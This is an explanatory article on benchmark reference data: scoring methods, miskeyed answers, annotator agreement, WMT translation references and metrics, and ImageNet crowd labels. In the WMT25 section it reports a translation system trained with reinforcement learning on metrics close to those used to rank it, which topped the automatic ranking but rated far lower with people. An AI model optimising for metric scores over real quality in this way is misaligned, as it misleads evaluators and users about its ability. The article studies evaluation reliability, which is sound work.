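# What benchmark reference data records, and whether AI scores measure capability or agreement

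## What benchmark reference data is and how scores are computed from it

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a standard test that researchers run on many systems to compare them. The word comes from land surveying, where surveyors used a horizontal groove in a fixed surface, the bench mark, as the reference point for measuring elevations (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*). Companies now quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

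A benchmark consists of items and a metric. Each item pairs a question or task with reference data, which is whatever people recorded earlier as the desired output (also called "gold" or "ground truth"). The metric is the rule or program that compares a system's output with the reference data and produces a score. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, each task is a short word problem, the reference data is a number, and the metric checks whether the system arrived at that number.

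A high score shows that a system's outputs resemble the reference data. It may also show that the system can do the task, but that depends on how good the data is, which depends on who made it.

Many kinds of people produce reference data. Professional translators write the versions against which researchers compare machine translations. Paid annotators label photographs or answer questions about a paragraph. Teachers and examining bodies write exam questions and answer keys, which benchmark makers later collect. Scientists write hard questions in their own fields. Software developers write tests for their own projects, usually with no benchmark in mind, and members of the public vote for the chatbot reply they prefer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 43.3% had new handcrafted items, 42.6% reused data from existing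 benchmarks, 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing sources, and 31.2% had items that a language model generated. The shares overlap because most benchmarks mix sources. Eriksson and colleagues note that it is often hard to trace a recorded answer to its author, and sometimes a script introduces the error. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a mathematics item whose written solution gives 6 but whose answer key says 12, because the program that prepared the key took the last boxed number in the text, which was an intermediate quantity.

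### Five ways of scoring

In exact-match scoring, a program extracts the final answer from the output and checks whether it is identical to the recorded one. This suits multiple-choice letters, numbers and short phrases, and it costs almost nothing to run. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching, and 40.7% used no other metric. Exact matching can reject correct answers, because two different strings can mean the same thing. Truong, introducing *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives the simple example of a grader that rejects "4.00" because the recorded answer is "4". *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests language models on Australian clinical policy, reports that "the entire limb" was marked wrong because the key had an underscore between the last two words. After such items were rewritten with lists of options,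 the number of models that answered one of them correctly rose from 0 to 27 of 28, although the paper acknowledges that the list may also have made the question easier.

A translation or summary can be worded in many acceptable ways, so requiring an exact match with the reference is unreasonable. Overlap metrics give partial credit based on how much of the reference wording appears in the output. When they only count shared words, an accurate translation loses points wherever it departs from the phrasing one translator chose. Some newer metrics use a neural network to compare meanings instead.

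Code benchmarks score what a program does by running tests, which are small programs that call the submitted code and check the result. A system gets credit for an item only if its code passes the required tests. Two solutions with hardly a line in common can both pass. But tests also record somebody's decision about which behaviour to check. A faulty solution can pass if no test covers the fault, and a correct one can fail because of a detail that the task description never mentioned.

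Some tasks, such as advising a patient or drafting a report, have no single answer and nothing to run. For these, experts write a rubric, a list of criteria each worth points. A grader decides whether the output meets each criterion and adds up the points. The grader may be a person or a judge model, a language model that stands in for a person. Judge models, with or without a rubric, appear in 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, and human ratings appear in 13.0%.

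Pairwise voting uses no prepared answers. A person reads two outputs for the same request, typically without knowing which systems wrote them, and picks the one they think is better. A statistical model then turns thousands of these votes into a rating for each system. The votes are the reference data, so it makes little sense to ask whether a particular vote was correct, though one can ask who voted and what they tended to like.

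### Capability and agreement

Every metric described above computes agreement, meaning how well a system's outputs match the record, but people read the result as capability, meaning how well the system does the task correctly.

Scoring a system by whether it matches the recorded answer is often fine. If that answer is right and covers every acceptable output, then, lucky guesses aside, a system matches it if and only if it does the task correctly. When the record is wrong, partial, or a matter of taste, matching it is no longer the same as doing the task correctly.

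*Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) contained a wrong reference value, a speed taken from a published paper. Before the value was corrected, twelve of the evaluated models had reported the correct speed and scored 49.82%, while the two that matched the paper's mistake scored 100%. Anyone reading those scores would have concluded that the two models with the wrong answer were the better ones.

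Reference data can also be partial, recording only some of the correct answers. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* shows a multiple-choice question on logical fallacies in which options C and D are two names for the same fallacy, but the key accepts only one. Even a system that knows the subject perfectly can only guess which name the question writer intended.

When a question depends on taste or word choice, there may be no single correct answer to record. VQA v2 is a set of questions about photographs, each with answers from ten annotators. For one photograph, the official answer is "london traveler", which three of the ten gave, and models that answered "Tourist" failed the item. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that at most three of the ten annotators gave the official answer on 13% of all questions, but on 53% of the questions that every tested model failed. The questions that look hardest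 in this benchmark are therefore, to a large extent, ones on which the annotators also disagreed.

Someone therefore has to check a lost point to find out what caused it. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), auditors assigned each apparent mistake to one of three categories. A model error, the only kind that counts against the model, means the problem and reference solution are sound and the model is wrong. A grader error means the model is right but the scoring program failed to recognise its answer. A benchmark error means the question or the reference solution is defective.

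### The score when some keys are wrong

For benchmarks with one recorded answer per item, simple algebra shows how far agreement and capability can differ. Let *e* be the wrong-key rate, the share of items whose recorded answer is wrong ("miskeyed" items). Let *a* be the system's accuracy on the correctly keyed items. Let *q* be the wrong-key match rate, the share of miskeyed items on which the system gives the recorded wrong answer.

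Correctly keyed items make up a share 1 − *e* of the benchmark, and the system earns credit on a fraction *a* of them by being right. Miskeyed items make up the remaining share *e*. There the system earns credit only by giving the recorded wrong answer, which it does on a fraction *q*. Adding the two gives the score:

*S* = (1 − *e*)*a* + *eq*

A realistic value for *e* is 0.06, since *BigO(Bench)* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate of 6% label errors in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. With that value, a system that is right on every item has *a* = 1 and *q* = 0, because the recorded answer to a miskeyed item is never the right one. It scores 0.94, or 94.0%. This is the score ceiling, 1 − *e*, the highest score a system can get by answering correctly.

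A weaker system with *a* = 0.95 that reproduces every wrong key (*q* = 1) scores 0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 1 = 0.953, or 95.3%. This is higher than the perfect system's score, even though the weaker system answers only 89.3% of the items correctly.

| System (*e* = 0.06) | *a* | *q* | Items it gets right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on everything | 1.00 | 0 | 100% | 94.0% |
| Right on 95% of both kinds of item, never matches a wrong key | 0.95 | 0 | 95.0% | 89.3% |
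| Right on 95% of correctly keyed items, reproduces every wrong key | 0.95 | 1 | 89.3% | 95.3% |

The two systems with *a* = 0.95 are equally accurate on items where the key is correct. The one that is less accurate overall scores six points higher because of the 6% of items where the key is wrong.

A score above the ceiling is thus evidence that a system is reproducing the key, including its mistakes. Since *a* cannot exceed 1, the identity implies that *q* must be at least (*S* − (1 − *e*)) / *e*. For example, a system that scores 97% on a benchmark with a 6% wrong-key rate has given the recorded wrong answer on at least half of the miskeyed items.

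A model can match a wrong answer in the key for different reasons. It may have seen the key during training. It may also have made the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, which is plausible when the mistake is common. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* reports that many keys wrongly treat percentage growth or depreciation as linear in "constant-rate" problems, and a model could easily do the same without having seen the key. A system that picks at random among four options will also match the recorded wrong answer a quarter of the time.

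Much less can be concluded from the score alone when it is below the ceiling. With *e* = 0.06, a score of 94% fits both the perfect system and one with *a* of about 0.936 that reproduces every wrong key. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) write in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, a study of systems that pick the intended meaning of a word in context, that a model that misses a mislabeled item "is penalized for being right".

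The ceiling is also only as reliable as the estimate of *e*. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, bases its estimate on two sources of evidence for each label. It puts label accuracy at 99.3% where the sources agreed, which was 62.3% of the test set, and at 93.5% on the rest, for a weighted figure of 97.1%. According to the paper, a model with accuracy much above that would be agreeing with the labeller's errors. The paper also notes that the estimate rests on 197 clips and one listener, and that its best model scores 86.13%, so wrong labels are not yet what limits the model's score. Small revisions to the estimate matter more when scores are near the ceiling. In the worked example, if a second audit lowered the estimated wrong-key rate from 6% to 4%, the ceiling would rise to 96%, and a score of 95.3% would no longer prove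 anything.

The identity also assumes that every item has one right answer and that the grader accepts it. A perfect system can score below 1 − *e* if a question is ambiguous or the grader rejects a correct answer such as "4.00".

### What agreement among annotators shows

Benchmark makers seldom know *e* when they publish, but they can measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators working independently give the same judgment on the same item. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) points out that agreement is attractive because anyone with more than one label per item can calculate it, even when the true answer is unknown or contested. Annotation teams often treat it as a stand-in for truth.

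The raw percentage misleads, because two people labelling at random will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *A*ₒ is the observed agreement and *A*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ)

The denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, and the numerator is the agreement beyond chance that the annotators reached. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information.

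| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 50 = 70 utterances, so *A*ₒ = 0.70. Annotator A chose "statement" for 30% of the utterances and B for 40%, so by chance both would choose it for 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. Both would choose "request" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. That makes *A*ₑ = 0.54 and κ = 0.16 / 0.46, about 0.35, which means their 70% agreement is roughly a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

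Lopsided categories widen the gap. If two annotators each label 95% of utterances as statements, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, so 90% agreement is slightly worse than chance. There is no settled threshold for a good kappa. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends that researchers also report confidence intervals and look at the pattern of disagreements.

Low agreement signals a problem, but the problem may lie in the label categories rather than the annotators. When Philippov and colleagues had three professional lexicographers assign dictionary senses to difficult words, agreement was only 0.537 on a version of kappa for several raters. Merging the finest distinctions between senses raised it. Disagreement can also come from individual annotators' consistent tendencies, which *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found in judgments on a sentence-inference task. These tendencies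 make it harder to defend a single correct label for each item.

High agreement shows that the annotators understood the instructions similarly and applied them consistently, but not that their labels are correct. Artstein and Poesio compare annotators to two witnesses of the same event, who may share a prejudice and both be wrong. If every annotator holds the same misconception about an item, kappa can be 1 even though the item's recorded answer is wrong.

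Two groups of raters can each be internally consistent and still disagree with each other. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared a judge model's ratings of summaries with those of two human panels who had rated the same material. Both panels were internally consistent, with reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83 out of a maximum of 1. The judge's ratings appeared to agree strongly with one panel's but to be uncorrelated with the other's. This is a single dataset, and the paper does not establish which panel was right, if either was. But someone who had hired only one panel would have had a good reliability figure and no sign that another panel might disagree.

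### Construct validity and contamination

A benchmark can have a correct answer key and still test the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics problems, but are more doubtful about using its scores to measure logical reasoning in general. Eriksson and colleagues describe an image model that identified X-rays of collapsed lungs with high accuracy by detecting chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. The labels were correct and the model matched them, but it had not learned to diagnose anything. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with evidence of construct validity.

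Contamination is the presence of benchmark items or their answers in a model's training data. It can be hard to avoid even in good faith. *BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of multiple-choice benchmarks, found many exam questions online as flashcards and on tutoring sites. Its effect can be large. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Narayanan and Kapoor in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming-contest problems published before 5 September 2021 but none of those published later. However, *Excess Separability* (2026) cites work by Magar and Schwartz showing that a model can memorise an item without using it to answer.

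The effect of a leak also depends on what leaked. *DCR* (2025) separates exposure to the test questions alone from exposure to the questions with their answers. Seeing the questions alone may help a model get more items right. Leaked answers can raise *a* and *q* together, because a model that recalls the key also recalls its mistakes. This makes miskeyed items useful to an investigator. They are the only items on which skill doesn't help a model match the key, so a high match rate on them needs another explanation.

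## Human reference translations: the WMT translation tests

The score formula in the previous section needs one right answer per item. A sentence rarely has only one correct translation, but test makers usually record a single translator's version.

WMT runs the best-known yearly comparison of machine translation systems. It began in 2006 as the Workshop on Machine Translation and became a conference ten years later. The organisers release new texts each year, research groups and companies send in translations, and the organisers rank the translations. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers a round with 60 systems. Participants submitted 36, and the organisers collected the other 24 from language models and online translation services.

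### How WMT gets its references

The organisers look for recent texts, so that models are less likely to have been trained on them. For the 2025 test they took news articles from February 2025, social media threads from March and April, amateur fiction and short video clips. Where they had enough material, they kept the texts that a prediction model rated hardest to translate. Professional translation agencies then translated everything, following a written brief. A different partner paid for each language pair, so several agencies did the work. Kocmi and colleagues think this may account for some of the variation between languages.

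The translators sometimes had better material than the systems. For Czech video clips, they first watched the video and corrected the automatic transcript. Participants received the video and the uncorrected transcript, but many translation systems can only read text.

The arrangement changed when WMT (2026) encouraged translators to correct machine output (post-editing) and planned no human reference for many language pairs.

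### BLEU

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002, and for many years it was the standard way to compare an output with a reference. BLEU counts *n*-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words. For each *n* from 1 to 4, it computes a precision *p*ₙ, the share of the output's *n*-grams that also occur in the reference.

If the reference is the eleven-word sentence "The committee postponed the vote until Monday because of the storm", an output that repeated "the" eleven times would have perfect single-word precision, since all its words are in the reference. BLEU prevents this by clipping, which means counting an *n*-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs three times in the reference, so the output's single-word precision falls to 3/11.

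Precision would also favour very short outputs, because a system can leave out whatever it is unsure of. BLEU therefore multiplies by a brevity penalty, BP. If the output has *c* words and the reference has *r*, BP is 1 when *c* is at least *r*, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) when the output is shorter. The full score is

BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

which people usually multiply by 100. Here are three outputs for the example:

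| Output | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee postponed the vote until Monday because of the strike | 10/11 | 9/10 | 8/9 | 7/8 | 1 | 89.3 |
| The storm forced the committee to delay the vote until Monday | 8/11 | 5/10 | 2/9 | 1/8 | 1 | 31.7 |
| The committee postponed the vote | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 0.30 | 30.1 |

The second output is the only correct translation. It scores far below the first, which gives the wrong reason for the delay, and barely above the third, which leaves out half the sentence.

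BLEU is more reliable over a whole test set than on single sentences, because researchers normally add up the counts from all the sentences before dividing, and much of the noise averages out. But a system that consistently phrases things differently from the translator loses points throughout the test. Several references per sentence would help, but each additional one costs as much as the first.

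A related metric, chrF, counts matching runs of characters instead of words, so a word with a different ending still gets partial credit. WMT25 relied on a version of it for Bhojpuri and Maasai, two languages for which nobody had shown that newer metrics work.

### Translationese and the human parity dispute

Translations tend to follow the word order and sentence structure of the original, which makes them different from texts that people write directly in the language. Linguists call such language translationese. Systems that translate literally have an advantage when the reference is literal, because their output is more likely to match it word for word.

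Markus Freitag, David Grangier and Isaac Caswell tested this in *BLEU might be guilty but references are not innocent* (2020) by having linguists paraphrase existing references as freely as possible while keeping the meaning. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as finding that standard references favoured translationese and that metrics ranked systems differently when they used the paraphrases. BLEU scores fell against the paraphrased references but agreed better with human judgments.

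How much reference quality matters in general is less clear. Kanojia and colleagues cite a 2020 WMT study in which metrics agreed with human raters about equally well regardless of the reference, and another from 2023 in which poor references made the metrics perform much worse.

Translationese also mattered in a dispute about whether machines could translate as well as people. In 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their Chinese–English system had reached human parity on news from the WMT 2017 test. Their raters, who judged sentences one at a time, found no significant difference in quality between its output and professional translations. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk had professional translators repeat the comparison, and found a stronger preference for the human version when the raters saw whole documents. Antonio Toral and colleagues pointed out that half of the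 "Chinese" test sentences had been translated from English, and so were presumably easier to translate back. The human translations were rated higher on sentences originally written in Chinese.

WMT has since dealt with both objections. It now uses only source texts originally written in the source language, and its raters see the surrounding document.

### Metrics that predict a human rating

Newer metrics use a neural network instead of counting shared words. Developers take a network already trained on text in many languages and train it further on old translations and the scores human raters gave them. Given a source text, a new translation and a reference, the network predicts the score a rater would give. Such a metric can, in principle, treat "forced the committee to delay" and "the committee postponed" as having the same meaning.

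MetricX, from Google, predicts an error score between 0 and 25, where lower is better. xCOMET predicts a quality score between 0 and 1, where higher is better, and also marks text it predicts a rater would count as errors.

Some metrics score translations without a reference, which researchers call quality estimation. CometKiwi is a trained network that takes only the source and the translation as input, and both MetricX and xCOMET have modes that work the same way. Judge models can also grade a translation without a reference. Quality estimation avoids the problem of a bad reference, but the only check on the translation is then what the model has learned about the two languages.

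These metrics are much better at separating good translations from broken ones than at ranking two good ones. Kanojia and colleagues used MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET, without references, to score translations that human raters had scored at WMT25. For two translations of the same segment, usually a paragraph, the metrics gave the higher score to the one that raters preferred 56 to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

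### How human raters score a reference

WMT bases its official rankings on scores from human raters, who compare each translation with the source text using one of two protocols. The organisers include the human reference among the translations, so raters score it too.

Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark every error, label it minor or major, and assign it to a category such as mistranslation or grammar. A formula then calculates a score from these labels, and a lower score is better. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) uses the common weights of 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for text that isn't a translation. A segment with one major error and two ordinary minor errors therefore gets 7 points.

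Error Span Annotation (ESA) is quicker. Raters mark errors as minor or major without sorting them into categories, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first is supposed to make the score more consistent. WMT25 used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for two.

Human ratings are themselves reference data, and their reliability varies. At WMT25, all the raters for a language pair scored one shared set of translations. The correlation between their scores was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, but only 0.28 for Japanese, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.17 for Maasai. For Serbian, a translation researcher re-rated 40 documents and found that the official raters had overlooked nonexistent words in the translations and marked correct passages as wrong. The researcher concluded that the official raters might have underrated the human translation, although Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored higher.

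### Where the references ranked

Kim and colleagues collected the MQM ratings from three years of WMT and looked up where each human reference ranked. Two of the campaigns had two references.

| Year and language pair | Rank of the human reference | Reference segments with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 English–German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30% and 36% |
| 2022 English–Russian | 1st of 16 | 41% |
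| 2022 English–Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86% |
| 2023 English–German | 1st of 13 | 59% |
| 2023 Hebrew–English | 1st of 13 | 30% |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 12th of 16 | 87% |
| 2024 English–German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 42% and 48% |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19% |
| 2024 Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32% |

A human reference came first in five of the six pairs from 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three from 2024. The error shares, from 19% to 87%, partly reflect how strict the raters were, since the raters also found the most errors in the machine translations in the two pairs with the highest shares. A counted error may also be very small. Still, a metric that treats the reference as flawless is wrong in a fair number of segments.

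Later results are more mixed than the table or the title of the *REBEAL* paper suggests. The title states that human references are no longer the best translation, but at WMT25 they were in the top cluster for six of the 15 language pairs that had them. A cluster is, roughly, a group of systems whose ratings are too close to separate them reliably. For Icelandic, the human translation scored 87.5 and the best system 77.6. For Chinese, the best system scored 88.4 and the human translation 82.1, which put it somewhere between 11th and 13th place.

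In 2026, human translation from scratch ranked first in Kanojia and colleagues' analysis of the ratings that WMT released, which covered 44 systems and 16 language pairs. Post-edited translation ranked eighth with every segment weighted equally, but second with every document weighted equally. Averaging by segment gives software text much more weight than speech, because raters scored each video transcript as one segment, while a software document supplied about 25. These rankings are approximate because human translations existed for only six of the 16 pairs and the raters did not score every system on the same texts.

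The language pairs, agencies, raters and texts all changed from year to year, and any of these changes could move a reference several places in the rankings. The English–German references did fall between 2022 and 2024, but one pair over three years is weak evidence of a trend. Kocmi and colleagues point out that translations for WMT don't go through the revision that a published book or a sworn translation would. The rankings do show that a reference from a professional agency may be better or worse than the systems it is used to score, and that someone has to rate it to find out which.

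Automatic judges can disagree with people on this point. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) had a language model look for errors in the WMT26 translations without a reference. Post-edited translation had the best average rank, 1.3, while translation from scratch was in the middle at 13.3. Before the human ratings were out, Kim and colleagues suggested that post-edited text might be more polished, or that the model might penalise the freer choices people make when they translate from scratch. The human raters preferred translation from scratch, which supports the second explanation, though the two rankings cover partly different language pairs. If that explanation is right, a judge without a reference can have the same bias towards literal translation that Freitag found in references.

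### First with the metrics, lower with people

WMT25 produced an unusually clear case of a system scoring higher on automatic metrics than its quality justified. The organisers had 60 systems and limited money, so they first ranked every system automatically and sent only some of the systems for each language pair to human raters. For most pairs, the automatic ranking averaged MetricX, xCOMET, CometKiwi and the grades of two judge models. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small system built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English–Bhojpuri.

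The human ratings looked quite different:

| From English into | Automatic rank | Rank with human raters | Its human score | Best human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Chinese | 1 | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Russian | 1 | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 87.5 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 89.2 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 78.5 |

Kocmi and colleagues suspect the training method. The developers had used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to raise those scores. The scores came from a larger version of xCOMET and from a judge model whose grading prompt was from the same family as the organisers'. The developers had therefore trained the system on metrics closely related to those later used to rank it.

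The organisers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that the automatic results might favour systems that generate many candidate translations and submit the one a metric scores highest. Several other systems that used metrics in training or selection also fell in the ranking once people rated them.

The most extreme case is Egyptian Arabic, where a system ranked first but scored 3.2 out of 100. Systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian variety the task asked for. Kocmi and colleagues note that quality estimation metrics would probably miss this because they usually don't receive the target language as input. That could explain most of the gap, although the findings don't include a breakdown of this system's errors.

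Human raters still put Shy-hunyuan-MT in the top cluster for Italian and Korean, and in ten language pairs it was the best entry among the small open models. But the automatic ranking misplaced it relative to larger systems such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the raters put in the top cluster for 14 of 16 pairs.

### What happens when the reference is wrong

Kim and colleagues built *REBEAL* to measure how metrics respond to errors in a reference. They took 705 English segments with German, Chinese and Korean references and damaged each reference in seven ways: adding typing errors, leaving fragments of English untranslated, replacing the reference with a translation in a third language, replacing it with a neighbouring segment, appending a neighbouring segment, reversing a negation, and swapping names for other names. Native speakers who saw a sample of clean and damaged versions side by side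 preferred the clean one 99.8% of the time.

They then kept a system's translation fixed and scored it against both versions of the reference. A violation occurs when the translation scores higher against the damaged one. Of the eight metrics they tested, three use no reference and so give the same score either way. These are the violation rates of the other five:

| Metric | Average over seven kinds of damage | Reference in a third language | Swapped names |
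|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 15% | 0% | 98% |
| BERTScore | 15% | 0% | 95% |
| UniTE | 12% | 4% | 65% |
| xCOMET | 8% | 12% | 27% |
| MetricX | 7% | 14% | 23% |

BERTScore uses a neural network to compare words by their meaning in context, and UniTE is an earlier learned metric. Most damage lowered the scores, as it should. The learned metrics had some trouble with references in the wrong language, probably because their networks handle many languages and represent similar meanings in similar ways.

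The metrics failed most on swapped names. When only a few names in a segment were wrong, the case closest to real reference errors, the violation rates rose to 38% for xCOMET and 30% for MetricX. Swapped names in the references also led chrF to reverse the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs among nine translation systems, while xCOMET and MetricX reversed up to 3.

Kim and colleagues' conclusion that no metric detects a swapped name is too strong for xCOMET and MetricX, whose scores fell in roughly three out of four cases. The chrF result is also odd, because chrF rose by an average of 43 points when the names in the reference were wrong. A correct translation contains the right names, so putting wrong ones in the reference should reduce the overlap. In the German example that the paper prints, the reference with the swapped name also differs from the clean one in most of its other words, as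 if it came from a different translation. The rise shrinks from 49 points to 33 as more names change, which would make sense if the swaps lower the score while a difference in the underlying text raises it. If so, the figures for the other metrics may be wrong as well, and the experiment would need repeating with only the names changed.

A smaller test used real errors by translators. English–German had two human references in 2024, so Kim and colleagues scored one as a translation against the other. They kept only the 288 segments in which the scored translation had no marked error. Its average chrF score was 59.9 where the reference also had no marked error, and 52.2 where the reference had one. But CometKiwi, which doesn't use a reference, also gave lower scores to the second group. Some of the drop therefore comes from harder source texts, and the test can't show how much.

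### References written by machines

Ten language pairs in the 2026 test had no human reference of any kind. Kanojia and colleagues built pseudo-references for them from machine translations, and did the same for six other pairs to compare pseudo-references with human ones. WMT (2026) labels each reference in its evaluation data as human, post-edited or pseudo.

Seven models translated 3,277 documents under up to five prompts, which gave about 80,000 candidate translations. MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET scored every candidate without a reference, and a program kept one translation per document. The first version of the program kept the candidate with the best average rank on MetricX and CometKiwi.

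A language identification program flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language. Nine of these were false alarms because the program mistook Indonesian for Malay, but most of the rest were real errors. Of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 54 were in another language, nearly always Russian. The same was true of 63 of the 198 Belarusian documents, which were mostly in Ukrainian. For one film dialogue, a fluent Russian version scored better than the best Kazakh version on all three metrics, so no weighting of the metrics would have selected the Kazakh one.

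To fix this, the program now took the MetricX scores of each document's candidates, reversed them so that higher was better, and expressed each one as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. If a candidate appeared to be in the wrong language, the program subtracted three times the language identifier's confidence from its score. In the film dialogue, the Russian version started at 0.82 and the identifier's confidence was 1, so its score fell to 0.82 − 3 = −2.18. The Kazakh version stayed at 0.71 and was selected. With the penalty, the identifier found no wrong-language documents among the selections.

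After that, the translations were in the right language, but many were not very good. Kanojia and colleagues entered the pseudo-references in WMT26 as if they were a competing system, and human raters gave them an average of 75.8 out of 100, which put them 13th of 44. The translations the program had kept from GPT-5.5 or Gemini scored within about two points of the strongest systems, while those from smaller open models scored 14 to 17 points behind. The documents with translations from smaller models were no harder, since Gemini's own entry scored 82.5 on them and 82.8 on the others.

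TranslateGemma, one of the open models, had the best average MetricX score. Human raters gave the TranslateGemma translations that the program selected an average of 54.1, compared with 80.9 for Gemini's and 79.0 for GPT-5.5's. Across the seven model families, the rank correlation between MetricX and human scores was 0.07, close to no relationship. It was also 0.07 within the selected documents that came without video or images.

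Part of this happens whenever translations are selected by metric score, because those that remain all score well and there is little variation left to correlate with anything. But Kanojia and colleagues had chosen MetricX because it did relatively well under similar conditions on the 2025 data, with a correlation of 0.495 among the translations that people liked best. That advantage did not carry over to the following year's texts and models.

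Even so, the pseudo-references ranked systems about as well as human references did. Kanojia and colleagues took 1,363 segments that also had a human translation from scratch and used chrF to score 30 systems against each kind of reference. They then compared each resulting ranking with the human raters' ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.83 for the pseudo-references and 0.82 for the human ones. A mediocre reference can still separate strong systems from weak ones, because its faults lower most systems' scores by about the same amount. The test covered only one metric and only language pairs that had a human reference.

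References in general remain useful. Kanojia and colleagues cite the findings of the WMT25 evaluation task, which compared how well metrics matched human ratings. Metrics that used a reference, including both simple string-matching metrics and learned ones, were among the best.

Pseudo-references work less well for scoring a system that helped write them. GPT-5.5 produced 23% of the pseudo-references and got the highest chrF score of any system against them, but human raters ranked it eighth.

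## Labels and answers from paid annotators: ImageNet, SNLI and SQuAD

Professional translators cost too much when a project needs hundreds of thousands of labels. In the 2010s researchers turned to crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Three of the best-known benchmarks of that decade relied on them: ImageNet for photographs, SNLI for pairs of sentences, and SQuAD for questions about a paragraph. Each has a test set and a much larger training set, and workers labelled both in much the same way. A model trained on this data can therefore learn the workers' habits along with the task, and both can raise its test score.

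Most of the famous studies of these benchmarks date from 2018 to 2023 and tested models that are now obsolete. SNLI and SQuAD are too easy for current models, and developers seldom report scores on them. ImageNet is still heavily used. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, point out that ImageNet accuracy remains the most commonly reported figure in visual recognition, and that most researchers still compute it from the original 2012 labels.

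### How ImageNet got its labels

The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to kitchen utensils. Nobody can keep 1,000 options in mind while looking at a photograph, so the makers searched the web for images of one class at a time, such as "school bus", and showed workers the results with a definition of the class. The workers said whether each image contained such an object. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the instructions encouraged them to accept images regardless of clutter or the number of objects. If enough workers accepted an image, the class became its only label.

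Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which a model's first guess matches the image's label. Researchers usually report it for the 50,000 validation images, because the labels of the official test set are not public.

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) distinguishes validating a label from classifying an image. ImageNet's workers only validated labels, so they never saw the alternatives. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues give the example of a feather boa labelled "quill", which looks plausible until you know that "feather boa" is also a class. Another photograph, of a desk with a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, is labelled only "monitor", although all four objects have their own classes. Some classes are duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", so a model has to guess which one the dataset's makers were searching for.

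### Whether later gains carried over to better labels

By 2020 the best models matched the original labels on about 88% of the images. Beyer and colleagues relabelled the validation set to find out whether the latest gains came from recognising objects better or from predicting ImageNet's labels better.

Six models proposed labels for each image, in addition to the original one. If all the models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it. They sent the other 24,889 images to five raters each, who said which of the proposed labels applied. A statistical model combined the answers, giving more weight to raters who seemed more reliable. The researchers then discarded images with no labels, leaving 46,837. Under the new scoring, a model is right if its first guess matches any of an image's labels.

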